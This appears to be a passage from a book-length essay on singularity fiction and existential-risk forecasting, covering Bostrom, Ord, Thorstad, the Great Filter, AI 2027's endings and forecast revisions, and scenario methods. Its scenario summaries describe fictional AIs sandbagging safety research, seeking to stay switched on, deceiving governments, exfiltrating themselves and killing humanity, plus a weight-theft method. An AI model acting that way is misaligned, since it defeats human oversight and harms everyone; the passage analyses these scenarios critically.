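Philosophers who worry about existential catastrophe combine Stapledon's time scale with the idea of a single turning point. The most influential statement of what is at stake is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom starts from the same fact that troubles Asimov's technicians: the stars are using up their energy. He adds that at present "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms".

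Bostrom estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10^13 stars. With technology that engineers have already outlined, the resources around each star could power 10^42 computing operations a second. A human brain needs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Under the more cautious assumption that each star supports only 10 billion biological people, the loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

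Bostrom concludes from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses only about 1 per cent of a billion-year future, while extinction loses all of it. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by a single percentage point. Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but people now use it mostly for the loss if humanity never expands at all, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* explains.

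The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway. Most people alive today will die before anyone settles another galaxy, unless a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing comes soon. Bostrom thinks nobody should put the chance of that below about 1 per cent, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. On this view, safety still matters, but so does speed, because delay deprives the present generation of its chance. Kurzweil's hope of living to see the singularity makes more sense on this view than it does for Bostrom's first kind of reader.

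The size of these numbers depends on the debatable assumptions that simulated people would be conscious, that their lives would be good, and that failing to create a happy person counts as a loss. A reader who rejects the last assumption can accept every figure about the stars without thinking that anything has been wasted.

### A dangerous passage to safety

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. It puts the risk from natural causes at only one in ten thousand a century, so nearly all the danger comes from human inventions. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has gained adult powers before adult judgment. If it learns patience, prudence and cooperation in time, it can reach lasting safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan had earlier called this stage the "time of perils" and imagined that civilisations on many planets reach it and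 either survive or die out.

Like a singularity story, Ord's picture of the future has a dangerous period now that leads to either ruin or a vast future. But in Ord's picture the danger lasts for generations, and governments and institutions do much of the work of getting through it. Once humanity is safe, Ord hopes for a long period in which people would think carefully about what to do before taking any step they couldn't reverse. Novels about runaway progress seldom include such a period of reflection.

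Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that progress will run away, thinks the danger in this picture doesn't imply a vast future. He argues that if humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, its expected future in years is about one divided by that risk, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Expected length of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years |
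| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years |
| 1 in 2 billion | 2 billion years, as in *Last and First Men* |

A risk of 20 per cent a century is about 0.22 per cent a year, which gives an expected future of roughly 450 years. So anyone who expects this and every later century to be that dangerous should expect far less than Bostrom's billions of years.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, then calculates what reducing the risk would be worth. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points. Survivors can expect five centuries in all, including this one, so the expected gain is half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it raises the chance of survival by only one point, but survivors can expect fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. In this model, removing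 all of this century's risk is never worth more than one extra century, however large the risk.

Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, but high risk in those centuries still limits the gain. If the value of each century grows linearly and the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, is worth only half as much as the present century. The value becomes large again if the danger is limited to a temporary "time of perils". Thorstad calculates the value of the same cut, assuming a risk of 20 per cent a century during that period.

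| Risk per century after the time of perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares two patients. One has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend and will then probably live a long life. The other faces the same daily chance for a whole year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever anyone does, and might as well enjoy the time left. A vast future therefore outweighs present concerns only if the danger soon becomes very low and stays that way.

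Thorstad doubts that this will happen. New technology made the present dangerous, and there will be more of it. Colonies on Mars would protect people against an asteroid, but would do little against a hostile superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. Ord doesn't explain in detail how humanity would become wise enough. Uniting the world would help, but several countries already hold at least 5 per cent of its population, so Thorstad calculates that a single world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason as those countries do to protect everyone.

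These doubts are reasonable but not decisive, because an expected value includes unlikely outcomes too. Someone who gives only a 10 per cent chance to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent should still value the reduction at about 16 centuries. To arrive at a small value, a critic has to be very confident that risk won't fall, or refuse to let unlikely but enormous outcomes dominate a decision. Cutting the whole world's risk by a tenth would also be an extraordinary achievement, so any one person's contribution would be worth far less.

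Thorstad also sets aside the outcome that matters most for singularity stories. He mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every risk, but says the question is too large for his paper. Prime Intellect is such a power, and its rule removes thousands of separate dangers but makes everyone's survival depend on one machine. Its nearly six peaceful centuries before the crash were therefore weak evidence that the risk was low.

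### Whether this century is special

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. He thought humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. Stories of runaway progress also assume a decisive period, but usually a much shorter one.

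William MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, distinguishes the claim that we live at the most influential time from longtermism, the view that our actions matter mainly because of their effects on the very distant future. A longtermist might think that the most influential time is still thousands of years away, in which case it could be better to save money and build knowledge for later generations than to spend everything now.

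MacAskill (2022), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the hinge claim, that ours is the most influential century, is false. Only one of the twenty million centuries in two billion years can be the most influential. Without other evidence, the chance that it is ours would be one in twenty million, so believing the claim would take extraordinarily strong evidence. He also argues that people's knowledge and resources have grown over time. Someone in 1600 would have known much less than we do about how to improve the distant future, and people in 2400 will probably know more.

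The argument from odds is weaker than it looks because centuries are not interchangeable. A choice about whether humanity survives can only influence the centuries after it, so an early century has more to influence than a late one, which may never arrive. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of an influential time ambiguous. For instance, a time could be influential because it contains a great danger or because its people understand that danger well enough to act.

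There is also solid evidence that the present is unusual. Thorstad calculates that if output per person kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, each person would produce more than 10^100 dollars' worth in fewer than 110 centuries. No economy could do that, so growth at today's rate must be a brief episode in any long history. But this period need not be decisive, since the century in which growth slows might matter more, or events during rapid growth might have no lasting effect.

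### Why the sky looks empty

If civilisations can last for millions of years, it is strange that none has reached us. Astronomers call this puzzle Fermi's paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is supposed to have asked over lunch where everybody was. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that colonising the galaxy would take between one million and a hundred million years. The typical Earth-like planet in our galaxy is nearly two billion years older than the Earth, so any inhabitants could have had a head start as long as the entire history Stapledon imagined.

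They could send probes instead of travelling in person. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station generates in half a day. Such a probe could cross the galaxy's disk in ten million years.

Some writers explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations by supposing that they accelerate and vanish. In *Marooned in Realtime*, the most likely explanation for humanity's disappearance from Earth would also explain the absence of aliens. In *Accelerando*, the minds around other stars stay at home because travelling would cut them off from most of their computing power. Ćirković traces the idea to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who suggested in 1933 that older civilisations had evolved into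 a "superreason" whose interests we could not imagine.

Karl Schroeder's novel *Permanence* (2002) gives a slower explanation, which suits the older tradition better. In the novel, intelligence is a temporary adaptation like any other. Over millions of years, and without any catastrophe, species come to fit their environments so well that they no longer need tools or thought. Ćirković objects that they would still have left large engineering works behind.

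The economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They include the first molecule that copies itself, complex cells, sex, tool-using animals and our present stage. None of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such a civilisation, so at least one step must be far harder than it looks. Hanson calls the total difficulty the Great Filter. If the hard steps are behind us, we have been lucky and our prospects are good, but if they lie ahead, almost every civilisation like ours fails.

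This means that finding alien life would be bad news. Microbes that arose independently on Mars would show that life starts easily, which would leave more of the filter for later steps. A radio signal from a civilisation at our level would be worse, especially if it came from nearby. Hanson thinks most of the difficulty probably lies in biology, but his example of a filter mainly in the past still leaves us only about a 1 per cent chance of avoiding both destroying ourselves soon and permanently banning space colonisation.

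Runaway AI is a poor explanation for why we see no alien civilisations. Ivliev cites a proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that AI destroys civilisations before they settle several planets. But a machine able to replace its makers could send out probes, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that self-copying probes would need AI. The machine in *Universal Paperclips* would be one of the most visible things in the universe. The robots in *R.U.R.* would be a much better explanation, since they kill their makers and then wear out.

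Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes a nonviolent filter in which intelligent species invent contraception and gradually die out. Dougan suggests that their machines don't colonise the galaxy because they never become conscious and stop working once their owners have gone. But copying doesn't require consciousness, just as crabgrass, Hanson remarks, spreads without any purpose.

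The empty sky is therefore some evidence that no machine like the paperclip maker started long ago in our part of the universe. It is weaker evidence about recent ones, because a fleet travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light from a thousand light years away would arrive only about ten years after the first light from its departure.

In *The transcension hypothesis*, the futurist John Smart (2012) thinks advanced civilisations turn inwards. Computers improve by becoming smaller and denser, and he expects intelligence everywhere to do the same until it reaches something like a black hole, which he considers an ideal place to compute. Outward expansion would then be a sign of immaturity. In this optimistic account, we see no other civilisations because they have all gone somewhere better.

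If Hanson's filter lies in our biological past, it requires no agreement among aliens, because they never existed, whereas Smart's explanation requires nearly every civilisation to choose to turn inwards. If 99.9 per cent of a thousand civilisations did so, we would still expect one to remain, and Ivliev estimates that one is enough to spread through the galaxy. Smart argues that turning inwards is a stage of development as regular as growing up, with extremely rare exceptions, but he has not shown that any law of nature enforces it. Hanson considers a similar escape into artificial "baby universes" and notes that this would explain the absence of aliens only if creating one reliably stopped any colonists from leaving, perhaps through an enormous explosion.

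A single large, old civilisation still spreading through ordinary space would be strong evidence against both proposals. Smart could call it a developmental failure, but several of them would contradict his claim that such failures are extremely rare. Hanson's filter would have to be smaller than he thought. Proof that travel between stars is impossible would also weaken Hanson's case, because it would largely explain the quiet sky.

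Smart also predicts that a civilisation's stray radio and television signals will stop, "without exception", as it goes through its own singularity, and that older regions nearer the centre of the galaxy will have fewer planets that show signs of life. Astronomers could check the second prediction with better telescopes, but they cannot yet check the first because they have no confirmed alien broadcast. Even if they detected one and it stopped, the civilisation might have died out rather than gone somewhere better.

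Ivliev cites a less dramatic possibility, raised by Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, that we are alone in the observable universe. This is plausible because estimates of how easily life begins are so uncertain. If we are alone, no other civilisation has gone through a singularity, and we can't infer from the silence how one would end for us.

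## Scenarios written as forecasts

There is no other civilisation's history to consult, so anyone who wants to know how a singularity might go has to work it out in advance. Since 2025, some forecasters have done this by writing stories that date each event to the month and inviting readers to check the predictions.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published online on 3 April 2025, is the best known of these stories. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. The team started from the present and wrote a few months at a time, asking at each step what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the decisions of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than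 a hundred people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result to make it entertaining.

### One story with two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain decides to build AI that is good at AI research, and each new model speeds up work on the next.

| Date in the story | What happens | Speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, compared with people working alone |
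|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 assists researchers | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 begins training that never really stops | 3 times |
| March 2027 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 write code better than any person | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers have nothing useful left to add | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research | 50 times |

These numbers allow for bottlenecks. In March the copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times faster because writing code is only part of the research. Only about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest comes from more computing power, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes AI progress as a whole about five times faster.

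Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and fear of losing the race shapes every later decision in Washington. By September, Agent-4 has goals that OpenBrain did not intend. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, so it wants to keep doing research, gain influence and stay switched on, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests, but does not prove, that it had been deliberately doing the work badly. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

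In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes the most trusted adviser in Washington. The American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own side that the other is building terrifying weapons, and both countries let AI run enormous robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal and replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves neither country. People live well on a generous basic income. Consensus-1 makes sure it can manage without people before it attacks, which Čapek's robots did not do. In mid-2030 it silently spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities and triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines.

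In the "slowdown" ending the vote goes 6–4 the other way, so two changed votes separate the two futures. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. Outside researchers question copies separately, catch them contradicting one another and shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds slower models that reason in English people can read, and uses them to develop a superintelligence in April 2028 that does what its owners want. DeepCent's AI secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. By the 2030s poverty is gone and people are settling the solar system under a world government that the United States controls.

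Even in this ending, ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether they ever give up that control. If they kept it for good and ruled badly, the result would be what Ord calls a dystopia with no way out.

The team wrote the race ending by asking what would happen next, and the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. According to a note in *AI 2027*, the slowdown was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. They also think it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. So only the race ending is a straightforward forecast, while the slowdown is closer to a description of what would have to go right.

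### A story without dates, and a plan

Yudkowsky and Soares put a story of this kind in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a code that nobody at Galvanic can read and concludes that it would achieve more outside its makers' control. It copies itself out of the company, acquires money and finds people to work for it. Eventually it releases a virus that causes cancers, and governments come to depend on Sable for the cures. As people die, machines take over their work, until Sable no longer needs humans.

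Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow their story. They think they can predict the ending but not the route, just as someone can predict that a chess champion will beat an amateur without predicting the moves. This position is coherent, but it means that no event before the ending could count as evidence against their story.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, published a third kind of story, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which they describe as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The two countries spend the time making AI safe and spreading control of it widely. Even so, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change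 the ending*. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the team were "not exactly de-growthers". Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls the story a wish list.

*Plan A* is a recommendation, so it can't be faulted for failing to come true. The useful questions are whether each step would work if governments tried it and whether they would have time to try. Having enough time looks less likely than it did in July, because the team has since moved its own forecast dates much closer.

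### How the forecast moved

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what its authors expected. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but most of them gave a later median, the date by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as a scenario in which progress is faster than in about 80 per cent of the futures the team considered possible.

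At the end of 2025 the team published a new model with later dates, which put superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, as quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The table gives medians for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

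| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. The length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling faster than they had assumed, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his threshold for an automated coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks. In August Lifland and colleagues added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. All the methods gave similar dates, but the ranges remained very wide. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

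Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", on 10 November. It forecasts a harder milestone, an AI that could fully replace the best human AI researchers. All of them now think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. *Plan A* had superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments did nothing.

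METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues infer from the new figure that the real speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

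The published story suggests a smaller lead for Anthropic, of only about a month. There, Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Since algorithms account for half of all progress, overall progress would then be about twice as fast, and it would have reached 1.7 times its usual speed around December 2026. Either way, one company's progress over a single year is weak evidence for a forecast about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and complains that forecasters should not have needed METR's report to change their minds.

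Moving a date can be a way to avoid ever being wrong, as it was for the believers Kermode described. But this team has moved its dates in both directions, published the probabilities it got wrong and tried to explain why its model failed, as people testing a hypothesis do. Still, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by about two years in eight months, so the exact month of any of these dates is unreliable.

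### What anyone can score already

The early part of *AI 2027* makes many claims that anyone can check. It forecast that by mid-2025 coding agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Anthropic reported 74.5 per cent for its best model that August and 80.9 per cent in November. The forecast for OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, was 65 per cent by mid-2025. Anthropic's best model reached 61 per cent in late September and passed 65 per cent in November. Both forecasts were right about the direction of progress but expected it some months too early.

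The first overall score that Kokotajlo and his colleagues used, in April, put real progress at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. By August they had raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, objected that the 65 per cent figure came mostly from benchmarks and data centre construction. The team's own scoring showed only 17 per cent of the predicted gain in how much AI speeds up its developers, the measure that drives the plot. A member of the team replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80 per cent of the forecast, had since exceeded it.

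Within months, the measure that had missed the scenario's forecast by the most had moved ahead of it. Some of that change was real, because AI sped up research a great deal in 2026. But the speedup is very hard to measure, as METR's experiments with programmers showed, so both results are less certain than they look.

Other forecasts are easier to judge. *AI 2027* has companies relying on coding agents from early 2026, and by that February customers were paying for Anthropic's Claude Code at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release. The story puts one American company, OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, which was wrong. At the start of 2026 the AI Futures Project saw several companies competing for the lead, and it wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.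 The story also has China merging its companies' AI research into one state-led effort by mid-2026, which has not visibly happened. The forecast that the stock market would rise 30 per cent in 2026 can be checked at the end of this month.

A good score on these items is weak evidence for the ending. The authors say they forecast 2025 and 2026 largely by extending straight-line trends, and that their uncertainty grows substantially after that, when AI starts to change the speed of its own development. A reader could accept every prediction up to December 2026 and still have no evidence that Agent-4 would deceive anyone.

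### Why a story is not evidence

In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), Yudkowsky complained about discussions of AI that begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films had recorded something that happened. Invented events show what a writer could imagine, but they are not data, and a thousand films about robot wars would not make a robot war more likely. The same applies to Sable, Consensus-1 and the pleasant ending of *AI 2027*.

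Gary Marcus made a similar charge against *AI 2027* itself, comparing it to a Netflix thriller and calling it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". He is right that it takes the form of fiction, with characters who vote, panic and leak documents in scenes that a professional writer polished. The scenes should therefore carry no weight as evidence, but the trends, task measurements and probability ranges that the team publishes alongside them have to be judged separately.

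Fiction also makes its claims seem more likely than they are. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second option, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

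Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding the invasion made the forecast less likely to come true, but the analysts rated it more than three times as likely, because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

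A scenario affects its readers in the same way. Every step can look very likely, but the chances multiply, as they do for the five premises of the argument about AI. If each of ten steps is 80 per cent likely, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance. For an even chance, each step would need to be about 93 per cent likely.

This arithmetic applies to the exact plot, which nobody expects to happen. The ending can be more likely than that plot, because other plots may lead to it. If Chinese spies never steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's managers could still fear DeepCent and vote to carry on. A critic who finds an unlikely detail therefore has to show that the ending depends on it, and a defender who says that there are many other routes has to describe some.

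The good-story bias that Bostrom described adds another distortion, because people mostly write and pass on dramatic scenarios. A lucky forecast can also look skilful afterwards. If a hundred people each wrote a dated story with a 5 per cent chance of matching the next few years, about five would seem prophetic. Kokotajlo became known partly for a 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted limits on chip exports and AI models that write out their reasoning, but overestimated the effect of AI propaganda. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill because it had an audience of millions before the results came in.

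### What a dated story is good for

A writer who has to say what happens next soon finds out which steps are missing. It is easy to agree that China might steal an AI model without considering how. *AI 2027* describes thieves using an insider's credentials to copy about 4 per cent of the model from each of 25 servers, roughly 100 gigabytes apiece. The copying takes a couple of minutes, slow enough to avoid a spike in network traffic. A security engineer can dispute any of those numbers and learn from doing so which defences would have stopped the theft.

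A specific scenario also shows what its ending depends on. In the story, Agent-3 stops reasoning in English and uses long strings of numbers that people cannot read. The authors say that if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned mostly in readable English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". AI companies can therefore try to keep their systems' reasoning readable, and readers can watch whether they do, whatever they think of the rest of the plot.

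A dated story also gives opponents something to answer, and the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, is a rival set of stories with two endings each. In one of them AI reaches a plateau, and models in 2026 "still fumble basic reasoning tasks". That has already turned out too pessimistic about the technology, whereas a general statement that progress might slow could not have been checked in this way. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government, contains five scenarios for testing policies. An official can ask whether a policy would work in all five without believing in any of them, so an unlikely scenario can be as useful for this purpose as a likely one.

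### Putting odds on the stories

Insurers already combine stories with numbers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a form that the American government sent to insurance companies. It describes an unprecedented attack, in which a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning and scatters radioactive caesium for ten kilometres downwind. The government asked each company how much it would have to pay.

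The paper proposes doing the same for AI. It starts from the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have seen, those they have only imagined and those nobody has thought of yet. Events join the first group slowly and only after doing great harm. Writing a story about an event nobody had thought of moves it into the second group, where someone can estimate it.

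The procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile they also revise their estimates for any real events that occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates into an overall figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

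Insurers use the same kind of mathematics for hurricanes. Catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. If underwriters gave a story a 1 in 500 chance each year and a loss of $25 billion, it would add $50 million a year to the expected total. An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes would leave out that amount. The method can also reduce people's fears, because the estimate for a frightening story may be very small.

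Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to work independently, which would keep a good writer from setting the odds. They also want "thick" stories, with many causes and many actions that could have prevented the disaster. Such detail could inflate the underwriters' estimates, since the forecasters in Istanbul gave higher odds to the richer story. Tversky and Kahneman found a partial remedy. When they asked people how many out of 100 individuals fitted a description, instead of asking for a percentage, the share who made this mistake fell from 65 to 25 per cent. Underwriters could estimate how many of 100 possible years would contain the event itself before they read the details.

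If two stories describe nearly the same disaster, adding their losses counts it twice. The bigger limit is that the model assumes a finite average loss. That is reasonable for a bomb in Atlanta or for the paper's AI example, a nerve agent on the New York subway. It does not fit the race ending of *AI 2027*, which leaves no insurers and no one to compensate. For extinction, the procedure could still give a probability, but not a meaningful dollar figure.

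### Telling a useful scenario from a novel

Science fiction and scenarios written as forecasts are both invented, so to tell them apart a reader has to look at how the writer built the story and what happened to it afterwards.

1. What should happen before the ending if the story is right? *AI 2027* has dozens of answers, with dates. The story of Sable has almost none. A novel can pass this test, as Vinge's *Rainbows End* does by describing San Diego in 2025.
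2. How likely does the writer think it is? Vinge never gave odds for his San Diego. Lifland publishes a range of dates that runs from 2027 to beyond 2070, which is far more informative than the year in the title.
3. Which details could go without changing the ending? In *AI 2027* the theft of Agent-2 could probably go, but the unreadable reasoning could not. If the ending of a story hangs on one coincidence, as the heroes' escape often does in films, it forecasts very little.
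4. Did the writer choose the ending first? Cameron could swap the ending of *Terminator 2* overnight because nothing earlier in the film determined it. The authors of *AI 2027* say they were not aiming at any particular ending when they wrote the race branch, though people who already worried about AI were always more likely to find that one plausible.
5. Do the losing side make reasonable efforts to win? In the race ending the safety researchers warn everyone and lose the vote, and afterwards people mostly stop resisting. Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment applies here as well, and this is one of the weaker parts of the story.
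6. Has the writer gone back and marked it? The AI Futures Project has done so several times, including on the points it got wrong. Its authors chose what to mark, though, so scores from people who did not write the story deserve more weight.

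## How the stories affect readers, governments and AI models

A story about runaway technology can affect people as soon as they read it, whether or not it comes true. Writers of these stories often hope to make audiences more careful, while critics think the stories make people afraid of the wrong things. AI researchers have more recently begun to worry that language models trained on these stories may imitate the machines in them.

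### What experiments on readers have found

Ed Finn, a scholar of science and imagination at Arizona State University, argued in the *New York Times* that stories about killer robots encourage a dangerous way of thinking about AI. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter had just tested a version of that idea in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018). They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Half the sample first answered questions about which science fiction films they had seen, and the other half first answered the questions about weapons, as Young and Carpenter explained on the politics site Good Authority. The survey also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

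Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears, few mentioned science fiction.

The experiment varied the order of the questions but not the number of films people had seen, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. An effect that appears in only one small group is also more likely to be a fluke. But almost every American adult already knows the idea of the Terminator, so a survey can measure the effect of a reminder but not of decades of such films.

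The reasons people hear for using autonomous weapons seem to affect their support more than the label does. Carpenter found in an earlier survey that the phrase "killer robots" did not change answers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Later surveys have linked watching science fiction to attitudes towards AI and gene editing, but it is similarly hard to separate the films' effects from differences in who chooses to watch them.

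Experiments that give people a story to read avoid that difficulty. In a 2016 review of how stories affect beliefs, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined 37 samples totalling about 7,400 people. The average correlation was 0.17, so exposure to the story accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's beliefs. The effect on attitudes was about the same size.

Researchers disagree about how long such effects last. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues had people read short stories about climate change and found small shifts in belief that were no longer detectable a month later. But in a 2007 experiment with 81 students, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter found that beliefs taken from a story grew stronger over two weeks, perhaps because the students forgot where the beliefs came from. The climate stories are closer to fiction about runaway technology, so a single novel about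 AI probably has a small and fairly brief effect on the average reader.

### Two films, a president and a vice president

A story with a small average effect can still matter if a national leader is in its audience. But Carpenter points out in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that people often claim popular culture shapes world politics without checking whether it does. She interviewed leading campaigners on autonomous weapons and attended their events to see how they used science fiction.

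In *WarGames* (1983) a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a national policy on computer security.

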